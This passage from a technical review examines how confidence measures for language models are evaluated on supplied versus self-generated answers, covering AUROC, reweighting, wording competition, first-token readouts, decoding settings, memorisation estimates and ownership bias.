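The equation holds only if the test has some chance of supplying every answer the model might give. This coverage condition fails in the 100-question example. Suppose the model uses greedy decoding, so it has one answer per question. An option then has weight 4 if it is the model's answer and 0 if it isn't. Even if the distractors include all 10 of the model's errors at 0.3 and 6 of its errors at 0.9, which is the most the figures allow, only 76 of its 100 answers are among the options. Calculated on those 76, AUROC is 0.76 and answers at 0.9 are right 90% of the time,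 the same as before the correction. The other 24 answers are all errors at 0.9, and no weighting can account for them because they aren't among the options.

The evaluator can find out how much is missing by adding up the model's probabilities for the options. In the example, the options cover 76% of the model's answers. Confident errors among the options make up 6% of all its answers, and any of the uncovered 24% could also be confident errors, so their true share is between 6% and 30%. The actual figure is 30%. The range is correct but too wide to help someone decide whether to deploy the model.

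With free answers, coverage is usually much worse than this, because π applies to exact strings. In the earlier example, the model wrote "local weather conditions" 6% of the time. It might express the same idea in other words in most of its other replies, and the test would count all of those as missing. To include them, the evaluator would have to decide which replies mean the same as the option, which is the kind of grading that supplied answers were meant to avoid.

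Reweighting can also be unstable where coverage holds. A common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted answers a weighted set is worth is

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose that 10 of 400 options have weight 4 and the rest have weights close to zero. The effective sample size is about 40² / 160 = 10, so the evaluator scores 400 options but learns about as much as from 10 of the model's own answers. With four options per question, no weight can exceed 4, but there is no such limit if the supplied answers come from another model. An answer that the tested model gives half the time and the other model gives once in a thousand has a weight of 500, and the result may depend on whether that answer is sampled.

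### Objections to using the model's own answers

If a new version of a model makes different mistakes, a test of its reliability ought to detect them, and testing on the model's own answers can do this. The drawback is that someone has to grade the answers again whenever the version, prompt or decoding setting changes, whereas a benchmark's labels last for years. But scores on supplied answers also change with each new version, so the evaluator has to rerun that test too and saves only the grading.

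Changing answers cause more trouble when the aim is to compare confidence measures. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) gives an example from image classification. One method averages the predictions of many slightly altered copies of a network, which also changes which images it gets wrong, so the method's score reflects a different set of failures. Generating the answers once and testing every measure on them avoids this problem. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* does this for four measures. When a method retrains the model, the paper has to test it on the retrained model's responses, because retraining changes what the model says.

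Comparing different models is harder. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that AUROCs on models' own predictions are not comparable, because each model has its own right and wrong predictions to tell apart. In the 100-question example, a worse model can score higher. Suppose a second model gives the same answers as the first, except that on 20 questions where the first was right at 0.9, it writes nonsense and gets 0.3. It is right only 40 times and makes just as many confident errors. Yet its AUROC is 0.675 (a is 0.85 and b is 0.5), against 0.575 for the first model, because its 20 extra mistakes are easy to spot.

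*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) defends AUROC against the criticism that it rewards inaccurate models. Across 523 image classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the classifier with the best AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. So AUROC doesn't generally favor inaccurate models, at least among image classifiers, but it could still favor the less accurate of two particular models.

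Ashukha and colleagues suggest a better comparison, in which each model declines the same number of questions and is scored on its accuracy on the rest. If both models in the example answer only the 64 questions they are most confident about, the first is right about 41 times and the second 34 times, which ranks them correctly. This tests each model together with its confidence rule, and a buyer would be choosing between such combinations anyway.

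A researcher may still want to know which model judges answers better, regardless of how well it writes them. When Kadavath and colleagues had models judge each other's samples as well as their own, larger models were better judges. Having every model judge every model's answers separates skill at judging from the difficulty of the answers, and it includes each model's score on its own answers.

### When the model makes few mistakes

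One objection, which will matter more as models improve, is that a strong model makes too few errors to study. With 46 errors, an estimate that the model was highly confident in half of them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, manufactured errors partly because natural ones are infrequent and unpredictable, differ between models and cost a lot to annotate. They had language models alter correct passages, in ways ranging from obvious to subtle, to build a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs. Rare cases cause a similar problem in medicine. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, report that hearing loss was so rare among children starting school that they had to recruit cases and controls separately to evaluate a screening test, despite the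 known risk of spectrum bias.

To make their alterations realistic, Qiu and colleagues based them on errors that models make, such as wrong numbers and dates, and used several model families to write them. But they still chose the mix of errors. In *Mycelium*, a review of benchmarks for detecting such errors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that performance on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily transfer to natural ones. They also describe a compromise, in which the model makes its own errors under conditions that encourage them. One benchmark withholds the passage needed to answer the question, and another selects real user queries that are likely to cause failures. The resulting mix still over-represents whatever kind of failure the conditions bring out.

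An evaluator can also collect more natural errors without grading everything. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and an automatic comparison finds that 7,000 match the reference closely. The evaluator grades the other 3,000, which probably contain most of the errors, and a random 300 of the 7,000, counting each of the 300 about 23 times. This is reweighting again, but now the weights are known exactly and every answer had a chance of selection. But a single error among the 300 counts as about 23, so the automatic comparison has to be fairly good.

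A shortage of errors makes AUROC hard to estimate, but an evaluator can still estimate the share of all answers that are confidently wrong. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions from its normal use without an error, AUROC is undefined. The evaluator can still say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of the model's answers to such questions are confident errors.

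## What the probability of a supplied answer says about what the model will say

An evaluator who computes the token score of a supplied answer also learns how often the model would give that answer itself. Under plain sampling, at temperature 1 with no truncation and with the same prompt, the probability of a string equals the rate at which the model generates it. To measure the probability of a complete reply, the string has to include the end marker. Otherwise the probability of "Boston" also includes the probability of "Boston, Massachusetts" and every other reply that begins with "Boston".

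If the model gives an answer with probability p, it fails to give it n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one appearance in n samples) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An answer with probability 0.001 appears once in 1,000 samples on average, but the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 samples. The evaluator can get the same information from a single run of the model by scoring the string.

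### Memorised text and rare behaviours

Researchers use this link to study memorisation. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including private details such as phone numbers. The usual test gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether greedy decoding produces the rest. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, compute the probability s of the true continuation instead. To have at least a chance c of seeing it, someone needs n attempts, where

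n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − s)

They checked this by sampling from Pythia 6.9B, an open model. They generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed chance of getting the passage matched the calculated one.

The calculation finds much more memorised text than greedy decoding does. On 10,000 passages from a collection of company emails, greedy decoding with the smaller Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3%, while up to 9% would appear with enough attempts. Because enough attempts could also produce text the model had not memorised, Hayes and colleagues repeated the calculation with emails from outside the training data. Practically none of these emails had even a 10% chance of appearing within 50,000 attempts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in tokens over several steps, multiplying together the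 probability of each token at the step that fills it in.

Another use is to predict failures that are too rare to show up in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wrote requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and computed the probability that the model would answer each one with a particular harmful sentence. If n requests have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one such answer is

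1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that a model gives a particular answer at least once across many requests can be high even if the probability is low on each one. Much of that risk often comes from the few requests most likely to produce the answer, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from those. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 requests and extend it to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the largest misses raised the average error to 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50.

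Jones and colleagues point out that a model can give the same instructions in many different words, and that scoring one fixed sentence misses the others. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The extrapolation still worked fairly well. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. This supports the extrapolation, but when a reply can take many forms, the probability of one sentence is only a lower limit on the rate of harmful replies.

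### One answer in several wordings

Confidence tests run into the same problem. Suppose the right answer to a question is New York, and the model's replies have these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Boston" | 0.30 |
| "NYC" | 0.28 |
| "New York City" | 0.24 |
| "New York" | 0.18 |

If the benchmark's options are "New York City" and "Boston", "Boston" has the higher probability, 0.30 to 0.24. But when the model is sampled, it answers New York, in some wording, 70% of the time.

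Greedy decoding would also give the right answer. If "Boston" and "NYC" are one token each, the most probable first token is "New", with probability 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42. After "New York", the probability of "City" is 0.24 / 0.42 = 0.57. So the model replies "New York City", even though that option scored lower than "Boston".

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, because different wordings compete for probability. In one of their examples, from CommonsenseQA, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't on the list. This may leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than a wrong option such as "puddle".

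Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". Suppose that "New York City" has probability 0.02 after the neutral prompt and "Boston" has 0.05. The ratios are 12 and 6, so "New York City" now ranks first. With the largest version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, the correction raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%. But on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the continuation of a passage, the correction lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging log probabilities over tokens instead raised it from 57.6% to 77.2%.

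To check that wording was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a task about causes and effects. They measured the probability of the same premise after each option, so the options in each comparison were scored on the same text. All the scoring methods then did well. The correction is useful for choosing between options, but its result no longer measures how often the model will give an answer. A ratio of 12 doesn't show whether the model will say "New York City" in half its replies or in one in a million.

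An evaluator can sometimes rule out that competing wordings caused a wrong choice without finding all the wordings. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the probability of everything outside the options must be smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the New York example, 0.46 lies outside the options and the gap is only 0.06, so competing wordings can change the choice. If the options had probabilities of 0.70 and 0.25, only 0.05 would remain, too little to close a gap of 0.45.

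This condition applies only to choosing among answers to the same question. In an AUROC calculation, a right answer whose probability is split among several wordings can still rank below a wrong answer to another question.

### Option letters and the first token

An evaluator can avoid competing wordings by labeling the options with letters and reading the probability of each letter as the first token of the reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this suited early models because they followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. A chat model can give a clear written answer, but it may start with "Sure" or a refusal instead of an option letter.

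Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the letter most probable as the model's first token with the option the model chose in its written reply. The two differed in up to 66% of cases on opinion questions and, depending on the model, in 9% to 51% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Larger models generally had smaller mismatches. The smallest Llama 2 chat model had the largest mismatch on MMLU, where its accuracy was 41.0% when measured from written answers and 34.9% from first tokens. These models date from 2023, so the reasons for the mismatch matter more now than the exact figures.

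Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways the method fails. The most probable first token may not be an option letter, or it may be a letter that doesn't express a choice, as when "A" begins a sentence like "A possible answer could be C". To fix this, they start the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and read the next token. Across eight models, this raised average accuracy on 14 benchmarks by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. The probabilities then describe how the model continues a reply with that opening, which it might never write itself.

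The method is still in use. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requests the 20 most probable first tokens, keeps the option letters and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If none of the 20 is a usable option letter, it gives every option the same probability. The distribution therefore looks complete even if the model was about to write something other than an option letter.

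*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which the model was very unlikely to give any of the supplied answers. The prompt quotes a multiple-choice question that ends with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asks the model to forecast how many of 100 readers, given only a short note about the passage, would get the question right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In 118 of 120 cases, the most probable next token for Qwen3-4B, an open model, was an answer letter, because the model was answering the quoted question first. The five numbers had a median combined probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, but rescaling their probabilities still produced a forecast for every question. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.49. When Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUROC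 rose to 0.62.

They found a similar fault in the default P(True) measure of lm-polygraph, an open-source library for measuring confidence. Its prompt offers the verdicts "(A) True" and "(B) False", but the library reads the probability of the word "True", while the Qwen3 models usually write an option letter or a label instead. The table gives the AUROC of three ways to read the verdict, on the models' own answers to 500 questions from each benchmark.

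| What the evaluator reads | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" (library default) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| "True" as a share of "True" and "False" | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| "A" as a share of "A" and "B", after a fixed opening | 0.63 | 0.87 |

On TriviaQA, the same measure ranges from slightly worse than guessing to very good, depending on the readout. The second row is surprising because the ratio of "True" to "False" was informative even though the median of their combined probability was at most 5 × 10⁻⁸. The rescaled forecasts of reader accuracy, by contrast, were useless. A tiny total is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. The evaluator has to check the scores against correctness labels.

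Comparing P(True) on supplied answers and on the model's own answers therefore requires using the same readout for both. Otherwise a difference in token handling can look like an effect of where the answers came from. A readout fault might also explain why P(True) was close to chance for Qwen2.5 32B on both reading benchmarks in *MCQA-Eval*. An evaluator could test this by adding the probabilities of "True" and "False" at the scored position.

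Scoring longer strings avoids some of these faults. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) add up the log probabilities of complete labels of equal length, such as "16-bit", because first-token probabilities often don't match what the model writes. This prevents a label from scoring highest just because it is shorter or because its first token has another use. The method doesn't show that the model would reply with any of the labels.

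Such shortcuts can affect decisions about real systems. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about patients in free text, but studied calibration in a multiple-choice version. Accuracy was similar in both, which is reassuring about the choice of answers, but a clinician who reads the free text would also need to know whether the confidence figures apply to it.

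### Decoding settings

Even with the right string and position, the probability of a supplied answer matches how often the model generates that answer only if both come from the same decoding settings. *JET* scores supplied answers over the full vocabulary, without the temperature or truncation that a deployed system may use.

Suppose two tokens are possible at some point, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the less likely token falls from 10% to 0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 1.2%. In 100 samples, the chance of seeing it at least once falls from almost 100% to 71%. The evaluator has to make this adjustment at every token, rather than square the probability of the whole string, because the rescaling depends on all the alternatives at each position.

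Greedy decoding can miss an answer that sampling gives often. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a memorised passage. The next correct token was the second most probable, so greedy decoding produced a different one and never returned to the passage. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step would reproduce the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

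The decoding method can also change which of two models appears to leak more memorised text. Greedy decoding extracted more memorised emails from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B. Under sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate for the same required chance of success, whatever the number of attempts. An evaluator who compared the models using greedy decoding would judge GPT-Neo safer to release, even though users who sample would extract more from it.

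Another rule is to pick the most probable of a few candidates. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used two methods to test whether six models refer to people with the right pronouns. In one, they put each pronoun into a fixed sentence and checked which version was most probable. In the other, they let the model continue the text and looked at the first pronoun it wrote. The results conflicted in 20.2% of cases.

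Some disagreement between ranking and sampling is unavoidable. If the right pronoun has probability 0.8, ranking always picks it, but sampling gets it wrong one time in five. Even so, cases that fail under one method should fail more often under the other. On one of the three datasets, the correlation between the two sets of results was between −0.05 and 0.18 for every model and pronoun where it could be calculated (1 is full agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance). So the ranking gave little indication of which free continuations would be wrong.

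One likely reason is that the model rarely writes the fixed sentence when it generates text freely. The first pronoun in a free continuation may also refer to someone else, which the automatic check would count as an error.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of a final answer y to a question x is then an average over every reasoning text r that the model might write:

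P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

An evaluator who puts the answer directly after the question leaves out the reasoning, r. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. Without reasoning, the model gives the wrong answer, 398, a probability of 0.3 and the right answer, 408, a probability of 0.2. With reasoning, it works out 408 in 95% of its attempts. The direct score ranks 398 above 408, even though the model hardly ever gives users 398.

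The evaluator could sample 50 reasoning texts, score each option after every one of them, and average the scores. This estimates the real rate, but it requires generation, so it saves only the grading. It also makes the token score less useful as a measure of confidence, because the probability of whichever answer the reasoning reached will usually be close to 1, whether that answer is 408 or 398. The evaluator may then have to distinguish right from wrong answers by how often different reasoning texts lead to the same answer.

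The evidence is mostly indirect. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examines the first token of worked solutions to GSM8K's mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model, gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most probable 0.0000003. When the researchers forced solutions to begin with these less likely tokens, the share of correct answers barely changed. In the base model, which had no instruction tuning, less likely first tokens did lead to fewer correct answers. So in the tuned model, the probability of an opening is a poor guide to whether the solution will be right. The experiment changed how solutions began and did not score supplied final answers.

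Papers that score supplied text often switch reasoning off. Guo and colleagues did so for Qwen3 wherever the prompt format allowed it, and Izawa and colleagues did so throughout, to rule out effects of written reasoning. This makes the probabilities easier to interpret, but the results may not apply to the same model with reasoning on. One of the reasoning models that Saukkoriipi and colleagues tested wrote a median of 295 tokens before its answer, which is enough text for the answer to change.

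No study yet seems to have tested this directly by scoring the same options with reasoning on and off and comparing both sets of scores with the answers the model gives. Such a study would need a model whose token probabilities evaluators can read. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, evaluators can read them for open models run locally but only partly for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns probabilities for just the 20 most likely tokens.

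### Right answers that rank first and never appear

A confidence measure can be right about a supplied answer that the model would never give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such cases in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions that asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These facts are hard to guess and usually have a single answer.

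For each question, they took the model's greedy answer, sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1, and labelled them all by answer matching. For the 64% of questions where the reference answer wasn't among the samples, they added it by hand. The candidates were therefore the model's own answers plus, for most questions, one correct supplied answer.

Then they scored all the candidates in two ways, which they call external and internal. The external score uses only the model's observable token probabilities, and its name doesn't imply that the answers came from outside the model. The score is either the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, or P(True). The internal score comes from a probe on the model's activations, which they trained on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

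They measure knowledge by pairing right and wrong answers to the same question and taking the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. This resembles AUROC within a question, except that ties count as failures. The table shows Gemma's scores for answers to the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
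|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually reply "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. Yet the probe scored both right answers higher than all the wrong ones, and P(True) was as high for "Volvo Buses" as for any other candidate.

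Across all the questions, the probe's share of correctly ordered pairs was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external score for every model and every kind of fact. The 40% compares ways of scoring the same candidates, so it doesn't measure how much results change between a model's own answers and supplied ones.

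The paper's other main finding depends more on the supplied answers. For 9% of questions, the model never gave a right answer in 1,000 samples, but when Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. An answer that the model gives 0.3% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so the model probably gives these right answers less often than that.

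A stricter count, which also requires the reference answer to have a probability below 0.01, gives 7.2%. This extra requirement should make almost no difference, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 would almost certainly appear in 1,000 samples. The difference may arise because the calculation leaves out the end marker, so that a short name's probability includes that of every longer reply that begins with it.

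Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much accuracy would improve if the missing answers were among the candidates. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on someone supplying the right answer, which nobody can do when the answer to a user's question is not yet known. A developer who tested the probe only with reference answers included would overestimate how much it could improve the system. But the result would encourage a developer who planned to collect candidates from several models, since one of them might supply the right answer.

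The 9% could be somewhat off, because a single wrong label can change whether the right answer ranks first. The models are also small and from 2024, and the questions are about obscure facts. Larger models may have fewer such gaps, or have them on even more obscure facts.

### A bound that works in one direction

Judging supplied statements is also mathematically related to generating correct ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for base models, which have had only their initial training on text. They divide all plausible statements into a finite set V of valid statements and a finite set E of errors, and assume that the training data contains only valid statements.

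The supplied-statement test is half valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half errors, drawn uniformly at random from E. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let c be the share of statements that this rule classifies wrongly, and g the probability that the model generates an error. Then

g ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

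The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model assigns to all the statements that pass as valid and the total that the training distribution assigns to them. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after initial training. Later training can increase it, which weakens the bound.

For example, a person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and "I don't know" also counts as valid, so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 20% of the supplied statements and δ is 0.01, it must generate errors at least 0.40 − 0.005 − 0.01 = 38.5% of the time. The version above leaves out prompts, but it follows from a more general theorem that includes them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already given a lower limit on the error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. As Kalai and colleagues restate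 it, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

So in this particular test, a bad result on supplied statements implies a bad result in generation, but a model can do well on supplied statements and still often generate errors. Suppose there are 1,000 valid statements and a million errors, and the model spreads half its probability evenly over the valid statements and puts the other half on a single error. The other errors all have practically zero probability and fail. Each valid statement has probability 0.0005, well above the threshold of 0.000001, so all of them pass. The rule therefore misclassifies only one error, which makes up one two-millionth of the test, even though the model generates it half the time. δ is also practically zero, because the statements that pass have a total probability of about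 1 under both distributions.

This model has an almost perfect score on supplied statements, and half of what it generates is wrong.

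## Whether a model scores its own answers differently from other answers

A model's confidence in an answer may depend separately on the answer's *origin* (who generated it), its *credit* (whom the prompt presents as its author) and its scoring context, such as the instructions given before the model scores it. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in its own answer, "Boston", and 70% in another model's answer, "Chicago". The model may favour "Boston" because it generated that answer. But the difference could also arise because the prompt presented "Boston" as the model's reply and "Chicago" as a user's suggestion, or because the evaluator asked about the two answers after different instructions.

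An evaluator can make a model's own answer, such as "Boston", appear to come from the user by copying it into the user's message. The evaluator can also make an answer the model didn't write, such as "Chicago", appear to be the model's own by pasting it in as the start of the model's reply.

A language model computes its probabilities from the tokens in its context, so an answer's source can affect its score only through the text itself. If an evaluator pastes in the exact tokens the model would have written, in the same place, every later probability is the same apart from rounding. The model's own answers can still score higher on average, because generation selects answers that the model gives a high probability.

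### Crediting the answer to the model or to the user

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, with special tokens marking which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, the role the model plays. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed each model multiple-choice questions from MMLU with one option at a time given as the answer. They put the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, so that it appeared to come from the model or from the user. Then they asked how likely the answer was to be correct, using P(True), a percentage, or a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", whose steps they converted to numbers from 0 to 1.

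The tests covered six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Confidence was higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, for every way of asking for confidence. The table also includes follow-up tests on questions without listed options and on GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI.

| Rise in average confidence when the answer is in the assistant's turn | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
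|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options, six models | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| MMLU without options, six models | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), six models | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), six models | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| MMLU with options, GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

The rise varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On MMLU with options, it ranged from 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 0.461 for Qwen3 30B's verbal ratings.

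Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". But in the main experiment, the researchers supplied the "own" answers by putting all four options in the assistant's turn, and the model would have chosen at most one of them itself. The follow-up tests without options also compared two placements of an answer. The study therefore isolates the effect of crediting an answer to the model, and can't show whether a model scores answers it generated differently from answers it didn't.

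Even the credit comparison changes the wording of the prompt as well as the position of the answer. The question about the model's confidence refers to "your answer" in the assistant's version and "the answer" in the user's version. The user's version also introduces the item as a question "with answer", without attributing the answer to the user. Some of the effect may come from this wording.

ECE on the MMLU options was also worse in the assistant's turn, by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for the verbal scale. For the last two, ECE rose by almost exactly as much as confidence did. This is expected if the models are overconfident at every level, because accuracy is 25% in both versions. The confidence scores for a question's four options should add up to 100%, but depending on the measure, they added up to between 135% and 243% in the user's turn and between 198% and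 315% in the assistant's. With so much overconfidence, anything that lowers all the scores improves ECE.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest improving calibration by moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. On GSM8K this lowered ECE by 0.08 to 0.14 on average, so the benefit isn't limited to questions with supplied options. The benefit depends on the model already being overconfident. If a model is right 80% of the time and its average confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.67, it goes from slightly overconfident to clearly underconfident. A uniform drop in confidence also doesn't change how answers rank, so AUROC stays the same. The study's main measures (ECE, the Brier score and average confidence) don't test ranking separately.

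The researchers explain the bias as a kind of self-consistency, in which the model treats having given an answer as a reason to be confident in it. They contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which should have raised the model's confidence in answers that appear in the user's turn. Training on conversations in which the assistant stands by its answers could also produce the bias, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

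Formatting can skew a comparison of the two kinds of test. An evaluator might leave the model's own answers in the assistant's turn but paste benchmark options into the user's turn, as many P(True) prompts do. The model would then tend to give its own answers higher confidence, even if the two sets of answers were identical.

### The same answer after different instructions

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang held the answer fixed and changed the text before it. They tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations of model and question set. They used a single prompt to ask each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. They then measured the average token score of that guess with several different texts before it.

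| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's turn | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question in the user's turn, "Answer:" in the assistant's | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess, then "Answer:" in the assistant's turn | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer, then "Guess:" in the assistant's turn | 0.732 | 0.757 |

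The AUROC rises from barely above chance to fairly good, even though the answers and their correctness labels are the same. The context must therefore be changing how the answers are ranked.

The average ECE is almost the same in the first row (0.309) and the last (0.308), but the errors are in opposite directions. After the bare question, the average token score is below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. In the prompt that produced the answers, it is above accuracy in all 20. A correction fitted to the scores from one context therefore works poorly in the other. When Kim and Kang tried this, the Brier score was worse in every combination than with a correction fitted in the context where it was applied, by 0.05 to 0.15 on average.

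Most of the improvement in AUROC comes with the instruction to give a short guess. Also asking for a probability barely changes the ranking. A likely reason is that chat models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so any short answer gets a low probability, whether it is right or wrong. Two other results fit this explanation. AUROC rose in only 9 of the 20 combinations for base models, and the shift between contexts was small when the questions had lettered options and every prompt asked for a letter. Larger chat models seem to have the same problem, since the shift was just as large in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

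The context can also change which kind of confidence looks better. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, which is higher than the token score's after a bare question but lower than the token score's in the prompt that produced the answer. A difference between a test on a model's own answers and one on supplied answers could therefore come entirely from their prompts. *MCQA-Eval* prompts for a short phrase before inserting each option, so its token scores should resemble those in the third row more than those in the first.

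To make such comparisons fair, Kim and Kang propose an alignment rule that requires the stated confidence, the token score and the correctness label to all refer to the answer the model gave. To show the problem with breaking this rule, they score the benchmark's reference answer but keep the correctness label of the model's answer. In the prompt that produced the model's answer, AUROC rises from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference answer gets an average token score of 0.460 when the model was right and 0.105 when it was wrong, a much wider gap than for the model's own answers (0.833 and 0.658). But the higher AUROC is no use to a developer, because computing the score requires knowing the right answer in advance.

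### Two answers from the same model

Kim and Kang also separated the effect of an answer's origin from the effect of the context it is scored in. They asked each model the same questions under a second prompt, which requested only a short guess, and about 60% of the answers came out differently. The model wrote both sets of answers, and their scores differ by 0.008 on average when they follow the bare question. When they follow the first prompt, the answers it produced score 0.187 higher than the others.

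An answer's token score therefore depends on whether the model would generate that answer in the context where the evaluator scores it, even if the model has already generated it under another prompt. On questions where the two answers differ, the first prompt's answers score 0.318 higher than the other set in their own prompt, but 0.121 lower after the instruction for a short guess. Greedy decoding alone produces this pattern, because it selects tokens that are probable in its own context. A supplied answer hasn't gone through that selection, so its token score will usually be lower.

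The selection also affects ranking. For the second set of answers, AUROC was 0.775 in the prompt that generated them, 0.730 in the first prompt and 0.573 after the bare question.

### Stated confidence in supplied answers

The token score measures how readily the model would write an answer. Stated confidence could be a separate judgement of whatever answer the model sees. Kim and Kang tested this by placing an answer after "Guess:" in the assistant's turn and letting the model write only the probability. When they put the model's own answer back, average confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any combination and about 97% of individual values didn't change, as one would expect if only the text matters.

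Next they supplied answers from elsewhere and compared the model's confidence in two answers to the same question.

| Comparison | Difference in stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Reference answer, minus another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
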